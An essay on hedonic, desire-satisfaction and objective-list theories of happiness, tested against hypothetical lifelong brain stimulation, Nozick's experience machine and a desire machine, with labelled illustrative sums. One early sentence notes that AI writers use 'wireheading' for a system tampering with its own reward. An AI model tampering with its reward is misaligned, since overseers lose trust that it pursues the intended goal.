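# Hedonic and preference-satisfaction accounts of happiness, and whether they recommend direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure system

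## What happiness is and what direct stimulation would do

Some philosophers identify happiness with pleasure, and others with getting what one wants. Still others think a person can have both and lack something that makes a life good. The disagreement matters in practice because, if happiness depends on the state of the brain, a person might hope to get it by stimulating the brain directly, without the friends, work, food and music that usually bring it about.

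Suppose a surgeon can implant an electrode that will give a woman intense pleasure for the rest of her life. The device is safe, the pleasure never fades, and other people will feed her and look after her affairs. She knows all this, as well as how the brain works and how her life would go without the implant. Nobody else gains or loses by her decision. If she wants only her own happiness, should she accept?

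The surgeon offers direct stimulation, which means acting on the brain's pleasure or reward system by electrode, drug or other device, without the activities that normally activate it. This is informally called wireheading, a word from science fiction that writers on artificial intelligence have since borrowed for a system that tampers with its own reward.

### Happiness and well-being

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) distinguishes two easily confused uses of the word, one for a state of mind and the other for a life that goes well for the person leading it. In the first sense, happiness is like depression or tranquillity, and a psychologist can study it without deciding whether it is worth having. Theories differ on whether this state is a balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, a favourable attitude to one's life as a whole, or a broad emotional condition.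 According to the Happier Lives Institute's *What does happiness mean?* (2025), about two thirds of people in a recent series of experiments took happiness to be an emotional state.

Calling a life happy in the other sense is a value judgement. The encyclopedia's example is Genghis Khan. Two people might agree on every fact about his moods and conquests and still disagree about whether he had a happy life, because one thinks that getting what you want is what benefits you and the other thinks that a life spent doing evil is a poor one, however successful.

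If happiness in the psychological sense is about pleasure, the woman with the electrode is happy more or less by stipulation. People still hesitate to call her happy. In *Utilitarianism for and against*, the utilitarian philosopher J.J.C. Smart (1973) had no doubt that an "electrode operator" would be contented and enjoying himself. He found it harder to say whether the operator would be happy, because he thought the word partly expresses approval. On his view, a speaker who calls someone happy must also be content at the prospect of being in that state, and most people, as they now are, do not like the prospect of the electrode. If Smart was right, two people can disagree about whether the operator is "really happy" while agreeing about everything that goes on in his head.

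It is better, then, to ask about well-being, which is how good a life is for the one who lives it. Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, separates this from other ways a life can be good, such as moral goodness, meaning and excellence. He imagines a student, Korva, who gives up factory-farmed meat on principle. She enjoys her meals less, drifts a little from her friends and family, and damages her health through a badly planned diet. Her life is morally better but worse for her. The distinction matters for the electrode because some of people's distaste may be for a life that is useless or unimpressive, which does not show that the life is bad for the woman living it.

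Heathwood also separates what is good for a person in itself from what is good only because of what it leads to. His test is to imagine the thing without its usual effects. A lottery winner who immediately loses all the money seems to have gained nothing, so winning the lottery is good only because of what it leads to. Stipulating that an electrode is safe works in the same way, because it removes illness, poverty and neglected children and leaves only the pleasure to judge. We can call whatever an account counts as good for a person in itself "ultimate happiness".

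### Three accounts of ultimate happiness

The standard division of accounts comes from Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*.

Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good for us in itself and only pain is bad for us in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* counts contentment, relief, gratitude and joy as pleasures, as well as bodily ones. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, held that a pleasure's value depends chiefly on its intensity and duration. Hedonists can agree that friendship and knowledge are good to have, but they think these benefit us only through the pleasure they bring. Hedonism is therefore one kind of mental-state theory, a view on which only a person's own mental states directly affect their well-being. On such a theory, winning a Nobel Prize, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*,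 can make a life better only through what the winner feels.

On a preference-satisfaction account, also called the desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true. Satisfaction here means that the world is as the person wants it to be, whether or not the person feels satisfied. Parfit supposes that he strongly wants other people not to deceive him. If they do deceive him and he never finds out, his life has still gone worse on this kind of account. He also saw that the account needs some limit. If he meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, hopes that she will recover, and never hears of her again, it is hard to believe that her recovery years later makes his own life better. Parfit's remedy is to count only desires about one's own life, a version he calls the Success Theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, economists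 came to the desire theory because pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas choices give some evidence of what people prefer.

On an objective-list account, some things are good for us whether or not we want or enjoy them. Parfit's sample list of good things includes moral goodness, rational activity, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge, and the awareness of true beauty. The bad things include betrayal, deception, and the loss of liberty. A desire theorist and a list theorist may agree that deception is bad for its victim but disagree about why. The desire theorist thinks it is bad because the victim does not want it, while the list theorist thinks people do not want it because it is bad for them. A list theorist can also include pleasure on the list, and can then grant that the electrode does the woman some good.

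### The electrode, the experience machine and the desire machine

Philosophers have used several imaginary devices to test these accounts. The devices change different things, though they are easy to mistake for one another.

The electrode changes how a person feels without giving them an experience for the feeling to be about. Smart imagines a man of the future who has separate electrodes for the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. He does a full share of work, then comes home and spends a few hours at the switch, with no ill effects. The surgeon offers the same stimulation but doesn't require the work. In both cases, the person feels the pleasure of a meal without eating one or even seeming to.

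Whether there can be such a thing depends on what pleasure is. Some philosophers think that pleasure is a felt quality, which sounds like something a current could produce unaided. Others, Franz Brentano among them, have held that pleasure is always directed at an object, as when someone delights in the day. If they are right, a current that produced a glow about nothing at all would not yet have produced pleasure. (The object might be very slight, though. Perhaps the operator takes pleasure in the sensation itself.)

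The experience machine supplies a whole apparent life. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She chooses two years of experiences from a large library compiled from other people's lives. After each two years, she comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two. In the tank, she thinks it is all really happening. Other people can plug in too, so she has no duty to stay outside and look after them. Nozick tells the reader to ignore who would service the machines and any distress between deciding and plugging in.

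He returned to the machine in 1989 and changed some of the terms. The user can program a day, a week or a year, but the question is now whether to enter for the rest of her life, with no scheduled breaks. Once inside, she forgets that she entered, so the thought that a machine produced her pleasures can't spoil them. She can add a random device if she likes uncertainty. The suppliers are friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy, who make the same offer to everybody.

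In 1974 Nozick asked about plugging into the machine for life, with breaks between two-year programmes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is therefore a little misleading when it describes the 1974 choice as one of two years and the 1989 choice as one for life. The breaks do matter, because some people who turned down the 1974 offer said that coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a worry about how life on the machine would feel. The 1989 version removes that worry by removing the breaks.

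Nozick asked whether a life on the machine would be the best life, or tie for best, on the ground that nothing matters about a life except how it feels from the inside. He answered no, because he thought people also want to do things, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with reality. He did not ask whether the machine is better than a life of torture, and he set aside whether anyone can know that they are not already on a machine and whether the machine's world counts as real in its own way.

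This machine uses electrodes, but its pleasures come through apparent activities, much as they do in ordinary life, so it is not direct stimulation in the sense given above. Its user enjoys, for example, the novel she seems to be writing. A person could consistently accept one device and refuse the other. Someone who values rich and varied experience but does not care whether it is accurate has a reason to prefer this machine to direct stimulation.

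*The Desire Machine* (Forrester, 2024) describes minor neurosurgery that makes a patient desire everything that actually happens. She returns to her real home and job, where nothing has improved, but nothing frustrates her any longer and her experience is uniformly positive. She also loses any motive to act, because she already approves of things as they are, and Forrester expects her to sink into lethargy. Unlike a user of the experience machine, who keeps her old desires and falsely believes the world matches them, the patient sees the world accurately.

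### The argument for stimulation

To state the case for accepting the surgeon's offer more exactly, let X be the correct account of ultimate happiness, whatever that turns out to be.

1. Ultimate happiness consists in X.
2. Direct stimulation gives more X than any other available life.
3. An agent that fully understands this, and seeks its own happiness, will choose what gives most X.

So such an agent will choose direct stimulation.

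The conclusion follows only if X means the same thing throughout. The argument equivocates if it defends (1) with claims about well-being in general and (2) with the example of someone smiling. If X is pleasure, the argument is the hedonist's, and it looks strong. If X is preference satisfaction, it is much less clear that an electrode is the best tool, since most people want many things that no current can supply. A device that changed their desires might do better. Desire theorists have usually thought that their view avoids the experience machine objection, but *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* (Lowe and Stenberg 2017) argues that if the objection is a serious problem for hedonism, it is a serious problem for desire theories too. If X is the goods on an objective list, premise (2) looks false for any list that gives much weight to knowledge or friendship.

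The reasons for doubting the premises are of different kinds, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

Doubts about (1) concern value, and no brain scan could show that pleasure is the only thing good for us. Heathwood thinks that we have to settle such questions by reflection, often on imaginary cases whose facts we stipulate, and the experience machine is the most famous of these. The dispute is therefore partly about whether our reactions to such cases are reliable. A hedonist can accept that most people would refuse to plug in but attribute the refusal to something other than an insight into what is good for them.

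Premise (2) is largely a matter for neuroscience. Smart relied on experiments in which rats pressed a lever for hours to stimulate their own brains. He took the pressing as a sign of pleasure, but an animal may not enjoy everything it will work for. He left open whether stimulation would spoil later pleasures, but he could imagine operators neglecting all their other pursuits, and the human race dying out because everyone had become an operator. The surgeon's guarantees remove these dangers by stipulation, but a real device would have no such guarantees. The comparison with "any other available life" also needs support, since a person who uses the electrode for an hour each evening and spends the day among friends might end up with more pleasure than one who never switches it off.

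The doubt about (3) concerns choice. Heathwood counts the fact that a life would benefit you as a reason to choose it, though not a decisive one, and a mother might refuse the electrode for the sake of her children. This is no objection to (3), which is only about agents that seek their own happiness. But someone might understand what is good for her without desiring it, and full understanding might change her desires. Stimulation may also change the chooser, and then it is unclear whether to judge the change by her desires before it or after it. Forrester raises this problem for the desire machine. Smart had noticed a similar problem with the electrode. He thought he could be annoyed today to learn that he would become an electrode addict tomorrow, while knowing that he would have no complaint once it had happened.

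## Why hedonism seems to recommend stimulation, and how some hedonists resist

Hedonism makes the surgeon's offer harder to refuse than the other two accounts of ultimate happiness do. If only pleasure is good for the woman in itself, and the electrode would give her more of it than any other life, she seems to have no selfish reason to refuse. According to *Utilitarianism for and against*, I. J. Good argued in 1962 that the experiments on rats reduce hedonism to absurdity. Some hedonists accept the electrode anyway, while others have looked for a version of hedonism that does not recommend it.

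### The case for hedonism

Nearly everyone agrees that pleasure is one of the things that make a life go better. The controversial part of hedonism is the claim that only pleasure is good for us in itself. As Heathwood (2013) points out in *Hedonism*, defending hedonism therefore requires arguing that nothing else is good for us in itself.

Older hedonists such as Bentham and John Stuart Mill argued that only pleasure is good for people because people desire nothing else for its own sake. Heathwood reports that almost everyone now rejects this argument, including hedonists. Parents enjoy seeing their children happy and fans enjoy seeing their team win, but it doesn't follow that they wanted these things for the sake of the enjoyment. The argument also assumes that only what a person desires for its own sake is good for her, which is already a desire theory and makes desire more basic than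 pleasure.

A better argument starts from the experience requirement. *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (Bramble 2016) defends a version on which nothing can benefit or harm a being unless it affects what her experiences are like. If so, the people who secretly deceive Parfit do not harm him as long as the deception never changes how anything feels to him.

Many people do not find the experience requirement obvious, so Bramble defends it with an argument about death. If fame could benefit an artist without affecting her experience, it could benefit her after she died. But although Vincent van Gogh, Emily Dickinson and Nick Drake all badly wanted people to appreciate their work, and all became hugely successful after their deaths, we still think their lives were unfortunate. Bramble concludes that posthumous success did not benefit them. The experience requirement explains why,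 since death ends experience.

Bramble admits that this argument is not decisive, because posthumous benefits might exist but be slight. It also works better against fame than against some other goods. Someone can become famous after death but cannot learn anything or spend time with a friend. A list theorist can therefore explain why death ends the benefits of knowledge and friendship without appealing to how they feel.

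Hedonists also argue that other goods matter only through the pleasure they bring. Heathwood asks us to imagine someone who has friends, knowledge and achievements but is completely unimpressed by them and gets no enjoyment from them. It is hard to insist that they do her any good. *Lopsided Lives* (2017) describes a life with very little pleasure and a lot of pain, but also much friendship, knowledge and satisfied desire. If adding more knowledge would never make that life good, then pleasure must matter a great deal.

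Hedonists say that people think friendship is good in itself because it brings pleasure so regularly that we stop distinguishing the two. Smart explains our disgust at sadistic pleasures in a similar way. Someone who got an electric shock every time they tasted cheese as a child would come to find the cheese itself distasteful. Likewise, sadists do so much harm that we recoil from their pleasure as well as from its effects.

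The example of the joyless life gives hedonism less support than hedonists would like. The value of an experience might be a product, x × y × z, where x is its pleasantness and y and z are other good qualities. If x is zero, the product is zero however high y and z are, but whenever there is some pleasure, y and z also affect the value. Smart offered this formula as a very rough analogy for Mill's view. Someone who accepts it can agree with the hedonist about the joyless life but disagree about the electrode, where x is enormous and y may be close to zero.

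To rule out views of this kind, hedonists have to appeal again to the experience requirement. Bramble considers the view that a benefit requires both pleasure and real fame. On that view, a woman who lost her fame without finding out would be worse off, although nothing had changed in her experience. The experience requirement rules this out, but it does not rule out a product in which y and z are also ways that experiences feel. The case for hedonism therefore depends mainly on the requirement, and it will not persuade people who think that Parfit's deceivers harm him.

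Bramble also thinks that a hedonist who accepts the experience requirement should say that pleasure is a felt quality. If a feeling became a pleasure merely because someone started to want it, her pleasures could change while everything felt the same. The usual objection is that pleasures do not feel alike. The philosopher Fred Feldman contrasts the warm, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing with the cold, invigorating pleasure of a beer on a hot day. Bramble replies that we are bad at observing our own experience, so two pleasures might share a quality that we fail to notice. Tense people, for example, often discover that they are tense only when someone gives them a massage.

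If pleasure is a felt quality, then the friends and the beer are only causes of it, and an electric current might cause it instead. This strengthens the surgeon's case. The felt-quality view has the best argument of any version of hedonism, and it also most easily supports direct brain stimulation.

### Adding up the pleasure

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bentham listed six things to consider in valuing a pleasure: intensity, duration, certainty, nearness, fecundity (its tendency to lead to further pleasure) and purity (its freedom from anything unpleasant). Most of these concern how likely a pleasure is or what will come of it. If we ask only how good it is in itself, we are left with intensity and duration. Bentham thought the source of a pleasure made no difference to its value, so the game of push-pin was worth as much as music and poetry if it gave as much pleasure.

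On this measure, the value of a stretch of pleasure is its intensity multiplied by its duration, and the value of a life is the total, with pain counting as negative. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that the woman is awake for 16 hours a day. Without the electrode, she would live for forty more years and average +2 per waking hour. With it, she would average +8 but live for only twenty more years.

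- Ordinary life: 40 years × 365 days × 16 hours × 2 = 467,200 units
- Stimulated life: 20 years × 365 days × 16 hours × 8 = 934,400 units

The stimulated life comes out twice as good, although it is half as long. One year of stimulation yields 46,720 units, so after ten years she has had as much pleasure as the whole ordinary life would have given her, and any further stimulation puts her ahead. In general, if stimulation is four times as intense as ordinary life, the stimulated life is better as long as it lasts more than a quarter as long.

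The sum works only if one hour at +8 is worth exactly four hours at +2, and nobody knows how to check that. It also leaves out several things a sensible person would ask the surgeon about.

One is risk. If she has an even chance of dying on the operating table, the expected value of the operation falls to 467,200 units, the same as refusing. At any higher risk she should refuse, and a cautious person would refuse at a somewhat lower one. Another is adaptation, the tendency of a repeated pleasure to fade. If hers faded evenly from +8 to nothing over the twenty years, it would average +4 and the two lives would again tie. The surgeon guarantees that neither problem will arise.

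The sum also leaves out other people. Suppose that her ordinary life would add +1 an hour to the lives of each of three other people, and that she would do nothing for them once she had the electrode. Over forty years, they would gain 700,800 units from her ordinary life. Adding her own 467,200 gives that life a total of 1,168,000, which is more than the 934,400 of the stimulated life. An egoist, who cares only about her own good, will still accept the operation, but a hedonistic utilitarian will refuse it because she wants the greatest total pleasure, whoever has it. Mill says in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that the standard is the happiness of everyone concerned, and that the agent should be as impartial between herself and others as a benevolent spectator.

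The utilitarian's reason for refusing stimulation depends on other people needing her. If everyone else has an electrode and machines do the work, she has nobody to look after. Utilitarians may then have a stronger reason than egoists to favour stimulation, since they want it for everybody rather than only for themselves.

### Why aiming at pleasure can fail

People who aim directly at pleasure often get less of it than they would by aiming at something else. This is known as the paradox of hedonism. Suppose a woman joins a choir purely to enjoy herself. While the other singers listen for their entry, she checks whether she is having a good time, and so enjoys herself less. Bramble quotes the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that the pleasures of study come in full only to people whose curiosity makes them forget themselves, and that artists have to forget the pleasures of creation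 to get them.

This doesn't refute hedonism, which is a view about what makes a life good, not advice about how to get one. A hedonist can consistently tell the singer to concentrate on the music, and tell people to care about their friends for the friends' own sake, because people who do that tend to enjoy their friendships more. The paradox has been useful to hedonists because it explains how pleasure could be the only thing that is good for us even though people who pursue other things seem to live better.

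This explanation does not apply to the electrode. The pleasure of singing depends on attending to the song, but the current works whatever its user is attending to, so she can seek pleasure directly and get it by pressing the switch. Bramble thinks that attending to a bodily pleasure often enhances it. A hedonist who used to say "forget about pleasure, and you will have more of it" has no reason to say this to someone with a reliable switch.

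There are two qualifications. First, Smart discusses Gilbert Ryle's suggestion that enjoying yourself means doing what you want to be doing and not wanting to do anything else. If that is right, an operator who wished she were at choir practice would not enjoy the current very much, however well it worked. Second, the paradox of hedonism might return during the day for someone who uses the electrode only in the evenings. If she starts to think of work and music as ways of passing the time until she gets home, she may lose the absorption that made them enjoyable. This problem would not arise for someone who never switches the electrode off.

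### Smart, Ng and Pearce on stimulation

Smart began with the usual hedonist defence of the higher pleasures, that they lead to more pleasure in the long run. People get bored with push-pin but not with poetry, and reading poetry may also make them more sensitive to others. Mathematicians who delight in mathematics contribute to the progress on which everyone else depends. Smart also imagined two brothers, one easy-going and contented, the other ambitious and frustrated. The frustrated brother might discover a cure for a disease and so allow many easy-going people to live in comfort. A hedonist can therefore be glad that some people are dissatisfied. Smart thought that in ordinary life, hedonists and admirers of the higher pleasures will nearly always recommend the same things.

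Smart saw that this defence might fail in what he called "a world made safe for electrode operators". If the pleasure were great enough and easy enough to repeat, it would no longer matter that it led to nothing else, and automatic factories could do the work. Smart thought the pure hedonist would have to call this the ideal society. He protested that "men were made for higher things", but immediately admitted that men weren't made for anything, since they evolved by natural selection.

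Smart suspected that most of his readers, like him, simply preferred complex and intellectual pleasures, and he did not try to prove the hedonist wrong. He suggested that this preference was unsurprising in a species that owed its survival to intelligence, but this explanation would fit equally well if the preference were a mere prejudice. Smart could accept that possibility because he thought that calling something good mainly expresses approval of it, so two people who disagree about the electrode may differ only in their ultimate attitudes. If someone wants to know whether the electrode would be good for her, Smart can only advise her to see what she favours once she has the facts right.

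The economist Yew-Kwang Ng is much more enthusiastic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Yew-Kwang Ng on ethics and how to create a much happier world*, he has worked since the 1970s on how to increase happiness, and he thinks we ought to explore direct brain stimulation as a means. His main reason is that he expects stimulation to go on giving intense pleasure long after the novelty of something like television has worn off. Each mouthful of a meal gives less pleasure than the last because natural selection favored ancestors who didn't overeat. Nothing stimulated their brains directly, so no similar limit evolved for stimulation. Ng has said that he would gladly be the first human volunteer.

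Ng doubts that the device would ruin its users. He thinks they would still want companionship, and that if addiction became serious the authorities could supply the current for only a few hours a day. He adds that human subjects have stimulated themselves for no more than about half an hour daily, and did not seem to find it irresistible. This eases the worry about addiction, but it also casts doubt on the claim that the pleasure far exceeds any other. On the invented scale above, half an hour a day at +8 instead of +2 would raise a day's total from 32 units to 35, a worthwhile but modest gain. Ng also assumes, as Smart did, that animals work for stimulation because they enjoy it. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that two researchers came to doubt this.

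David Pearce, a British philosopher who campaigns for the abolition of suffering through biotechnology, agrees with Ng that the pleasure would not wear off. HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism*, an essay on Pearce's website, claims that people can get bored of anything except stimulation of the pleasure centres. But in conversation with Raal (2025), in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, Pearce chose genes over drugs and electrodes as the way to make people happier. He would like to edit the human genome so that people are much happier by default but still have better and worse moments. If our present range of feeling runs from −10 to +10, he suggests, our descendants' might run from +70 to +100. A setback would bring them down to +70. They would know from the drop that something had gone wrong, but they would still feel better than anyone alive today does at their best.

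Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, argues for keeping dips in happiness because intelligence requires sensitivity to good and bad news. Self-stimulation is uniformly rewarding, so he doubts it is compatible with critical insight. He also thinks creatures in permanent ecstasy about nothing in particular would not last, whereas those whose happiness responds to their surroundings could look after themselves indefinitely.

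A hedonist can accept both reasons, but they concern what keeps the pleasure going. The surgeon has promised that other people will look after the woman's affairs, so she does not need to be clever. Suppose that a life of gradients would average +85, the middle of Pearce's range, and that uniform bliss would be +100. The uniform life is then better on Bentham's measure if it lasts more than 85 per cent as long. Pearce accepts a similar conclusion about classical utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total balance of pleasure over pain. He thinks it seems to commit its followers to converting all the matter they can reach, including people and animals, into "utilitronium", a hypothetical material optimised for pure bliss. He says that even they must work for intelligent gradients for the foreseeable future, though this settles only what they should do first.

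In an interview with William Joy on HedWeb, Pearce describes himself as a "lexical" negative utilitarian, someone who puts the reduction of suffering first and counts happiness only to break ties. Neither a life at a steady +100 nor a life between +70 and +100 contains any suffering, so the choice between them matters less to him than to a classical utilitarian. He also doesn't object to illusion as such. He told Raal that he would love to enter an experience machine in his old age, once he had fulfilled his duties to others.

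None of the three gives the woman a hedonist's reason to refuse. Smart reports a preference for other pleasures, Ng would accept, and Pearce's reasons mostly disappear if the surgeon's guarantees hold. A hedonist who wants to refuse has to count pleasure differently.

### Mill and the quality of pleasures

Mill thought that some pleasures are better than others of the same intensity and duration. He put the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral sentiments above those of mere sensation, and he relied on the judgement of people who have experienced both kinds. Heathwood stresses that Mill's claim is about how good the pleasures are in themselves. Bentham could have agreed that reading has better effects than drinking.

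Suppose that half of the hours in the woman's ordinary life contain higher pleasures, and that a higher pleasure counts w times as much as a lower one of the same intensity. Forty years of that life are then worth 467,200 × (w + 1) ÷ 2 units, which is more than the stimulated life's 934,400 if w is greater than 3. In that case, Mill can recommend that she refuse the stimulation. But the surgeon can offer a stronger current, and for any fixed w, the stimulated life is worth more at some intensity. Mill can avoid this result only by saying that no quantity of lower pleasure could outweigh the higher ones.

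The usual objection to a hedonist introducing w, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, is a dilemma for Mill. If higher pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, then quality is just quantity, and the electrode is better whenever it produces enough pleasure. If they are better for some other reason, such as their nobility, then something besides pleasure is good for us. The encyclopedia suggests that Mill's best defence is to say that there are several basic kinds of pleasure, and that the differences between the kinds affect their value directly. This keeps all the value inside pleasure, but it doesn't explain why the felt character of reading *King Lear* should count for more than that of a warm bath if the bath is more pleasant. Crisp and Kringelbach (2017), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited*, add that recent evidence from neuroscience counts against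 Mill's distinction.

Some hedonists may want to keep the distinction anyway, because dropping it also has uncomfortable implications. Smart noticed that if a contented sheep is as well off as a contented philosopher, then ideally we ought to have fewer people and many more sheep. By the same reasoning, contented fish or beetles might be as well off as philosophers too.

Even if Mill's view is a kind of hedonism, it gives the woman a reason only to refuse a crude device and wait for a better one, because it places the higher quality in the experience. A machine that gave her the experience of understanding *King Lear*, including the thoughts and the sorrow, would also give her the higher pleasure, whether or not she was reading anything. Such a machine would be closer to Nozick's than to the surgeon's, since an intellectual pleasure requires something to think about.

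### Bramble and repeated pleasures

Bramble has two replies to the complaint that hedonism is fit only for pigs, and both are relevant to brain stimulation. He considers Feldman's character Porky, who spends his whole life having sex with pigs in a sty, enjoys it greatly, and never gets bored, lonely or ill. Porky does not seem very well off, however long his life lasts. Some hedonists insist that he is, but Bramble thinks they accept this conclusion too easily.

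Bramble's first reply is that bodily pleasures may be less pleasurable than they seem. He thinks people confuse how noticeable a pleasure is with how pleasurable it is, both of which can be called intensity. Pleasures are easy to notice when they have a definite place in the body, come on suddenly, and don't require us to think about something else. The pleasures of love and learning usually lack all three features, so they may be far more pleasurable than we notice. The surgeon's promise of "intense pleasure" is therefore ambiguous, because she may be offering something impossible to ignore that is no better than a good friendship.

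That is a reasonable question to ask a real surgeon, but it cannot settle the imaginary case, where we can stipulate that the pleasure is as great as any pleasure can be. Bramble's second reply is that a purely repeated pleasure, one that brings nothing qualitatively new, adds nothing in itself to the value of a life. On his view, pleasure's contribution to that value depends on which kinds of pleasure someone has felt and how intensely she has felt each.

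If Bramble is right, Bentham's sum of 934,400 units is the wrong measure of what the woman gains from twenty years at an unchanging +8. She gains one kind of pleasure, which she has had in full almost as soon as the surgeon switches on the current. After that she gains nothing more, and she loses the variety she would have found in other people, books and music.

This is hard to accept when applied to small pleasures. It seems to imply that a woman who enjoys the same cup of coffee every morning gains nothing from it after the first. Bramble replies that such pleasures are often not quite the same, because the company or the conversation changes, and that those that really are the same can still be useful, by relaxing us or keeping us going until something new turns up. But his final formula treats pain in the same way as pleasure, and this seems much harder to believe. If two people have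 felt the same kinds of pain to the same degree, one for an afternoon and the other for ten years, the formula implies that the second is no worse off in that respect, apart from any other effects the longer suffering had on her.

Bramble's theory counts as hedonism by his own definition, which says that two beings who have felt the same pleasures and pains must be equally well off in every respect. This definition is lenient. He admits that it would also include a theory on which pain is good and pleasure is bad, though this doesn't worry him much. Critics object that a hedonist must value each pleasure in proportion to its pleasantness. Bramble answers that a hedonist may use any rule that respects the experience requirement, and that a rule about variety does. His answer seems fair, because variety is a feature of how a life feels, and valuing it is not a covert way of valuing friendship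 or truth.

Bramble would find it harder to refuse an electrode that produced a new kind of pleasure every day. Heathwood raised a similar possibility about Porky, who could move to new farms and other animals. Bramble doubted that this would add many new kinds of pleasure, since Porky would have much the same feelings in new surroundings. That reply is weaker against an electrode that produces new feelings directly, if such a device is possible.

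Bramble is more cautious about the experience machine than most hedonists. He suggests that it might be unable to provide the full pleasures of love. People who do not love us tend to get things slightly wrong, laughing a moment late or missing the times when we need comfort, and a machine that does not love its user might fail in the same way. As support, he observes that many people would happily enter a shared machine with their friends. But he concedes that if a machine could provide all of these pleasures, plugging in would be best for the user.

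Bramble also describes a machine that calculates all the experiences someone would have had outside it and then gives her exactly those. He thinks entering this machine would make no difference to her well-being. So he has a reason to refuse the simple electrode, but none to refuse an artificial life that feels at least as good and as varied as the real one.

### Feldman and pleasure as an attitude

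Feldman takes pleasure to be the attitude of being pleased about something. This attitude need not involve any special feeling, although he recognises sensory pleasures that do. Someone might be pleased that her daughter has passed an exam without having any such feeling. Any theory that treats pleasure as an attitude can explain what the pleasures of sunbathing and drinking cold beer have in common. Some philosophers also explain the attitude itself as a kind of desire.

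This alone does not stop the surgeon, since the woman could be pleased about the sensation itself.

But Feldman has also described versions of hedonism in which the value of a pleasure depends on its object as well as its amount. In one version, a pleasure is worth more if what the person is pleased about is true. This version gives less value to the pleasure of someone in Nozick's machine who is delighted to have written a novel that does not exist. But it does not lower the value of the woman's pleasure from the electrode, because she is pleased that she is having a wonderful sensation, and she is having one.

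The other version adjusts for desert, meaning how far the object deserves to please anyone. A hedonist could say that a sensation caused by a wire deserves rather little. In the illustrative sum, forty years of ordinary life are better than twenty on the electrode if each hour of stimulation counts for less than half its intensity and ordinary pleasures count in full. This is the most direct of these proposals for reducing the value of stimulation, and it would apply equally to a stronger current if a sensation deserved less and less of the extra pleasure people took in it.

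It also looks the least like hedonism. To apply it, we have to decide which things deserve to please us, and we cannot learn that by measuring how much they do. A list theorist who valued the enjoyment of worthwhile things would have to make the same judgements. Heathwood calls these theories "ostensible" forms of hedonism and notes that other philosophers question whether they are genuine.

The adjustment for truth also prevents Feldman from defending hedonism by appealing to the experience requirement. Suppose two businessmen have lives that feel exactly the same, and each is pleased that his family loves him, but only one of them is right. If the one who is right is better off, then something has benefited him without affecting his experience. Feldman can say this, and many people will agree with him, but it contradicts the experience requirement.

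The adjustments would not rule out every device, either. One device might change the woman's attitudes but leave her surroundings and beliefs alone. She would look at a real mountain or follow a real proof, and be far more pleased about it than anyone has ever been. Her pleasure would have a true and deserving object, so it would keep its full value on either version. Perhaps no surgeon could build such a device, but if one could, Feldman's adjusted hedonism would recommend it for much the same reason that Bentham's recommends the electrode.

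## What preference accounts say about the experience machine

Feldman has to adjust hedonism to give less value to a pleasure that rests on a mistake. A preference-satisfaction account seems to need no such adjustment, because it already makes well-being depend on whether the world is as the person wants it to be. Many philosophers who think the experience machine refutes hedonism have therefore accepted a desire theory instead.

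### The standard theory

On the standard theory, as Heathwood describes it in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, it is good in itself for a person when one of her desires is fulfilled, and bad for her when one is not. Stronger desires count for more, and a desire can be fulfilled without her knowing it.

Most desire theorists count only what a person wants for its own sake. Heathwood imagines a woman who hopes for snow in the mountains only because she has booked a skiing trip. If it snows after she has had to cancel, she gets the snow she wanted but gains nothing from it.

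Suppose Ruth, a would-be novelist, wants three things for their own sake: to write a good novel, to have close friends, and to feel calm. Let the strengths of these desires be 10, 8 and 4. If she stays off the machine, she will write the novel and keep her friends, but the work will make her anxious. If she plugs in, she will feel calm and will seem to have the novel and the friends. We add the strength of each desire that is satisfied and subtract the strength of each that is not.

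- Ordinary life: 10 + 8 − 4 = 14
- The machine: −10 − 8 + 4 = −14

The standard preference theory implies that Ruth should refuse the machine. She wants to write a novel, and the machine would only make it seem to her that she had. It would satisfy only her desire about how she feels, so she would be badly off there without ever knowing it.

This result depends on how well Ruth's life would go outside the machine. If she were going to abandon the novel, lose her friends and stay anxious, her ordinary life would score −22, and the machine would be better for her. To avoid this, a desire theorist can point out that most people also want contact with reality. Ruth satisfies that desire by staying out of the machine, however badly everything else goes. If we add this desire with a strength of 5, her failed life scores −17, which is higher than the machine's −19.

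Some desire theorists ask which whole life a person most wants to lead, rather than adding up her separate desires. She may most want a life in which fewer of her desires come true. If Ruth would rather have a real life than an imaginary one, these theorists will also tell her to refuse the machine.

### Someone who wants only the experiences

According to the standard theory, Ruth does better outside the machine only because of what she happens to want. Another novelist, Clara, has three desires with the same strengths as Ruth's, but all of hers are about experience. She wants to know what it is like to write a good novel and to have close friends, and she wants to feel calm. An ordinary life like Ruth's would satisfy the first two desires and score 14. The machine would satisfy all three and score 22. The theory therefore implies that Clara should plug in, although each choice would feel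 exactly the same to her as it would to Ruth.

Lowe and Stenberg raise two objections to desire theories, and one closely resembles the familiar objection to hedonism. In a survey article on the machine, Bramble gives the objection to hedonism two premises: plugging in would not be best for a person, and hedonism implies that it would. A critic can use Clara's case to argue similarly that if plugging in would not be best for her, and the desire theory implies that it would, then the desire theory is false.

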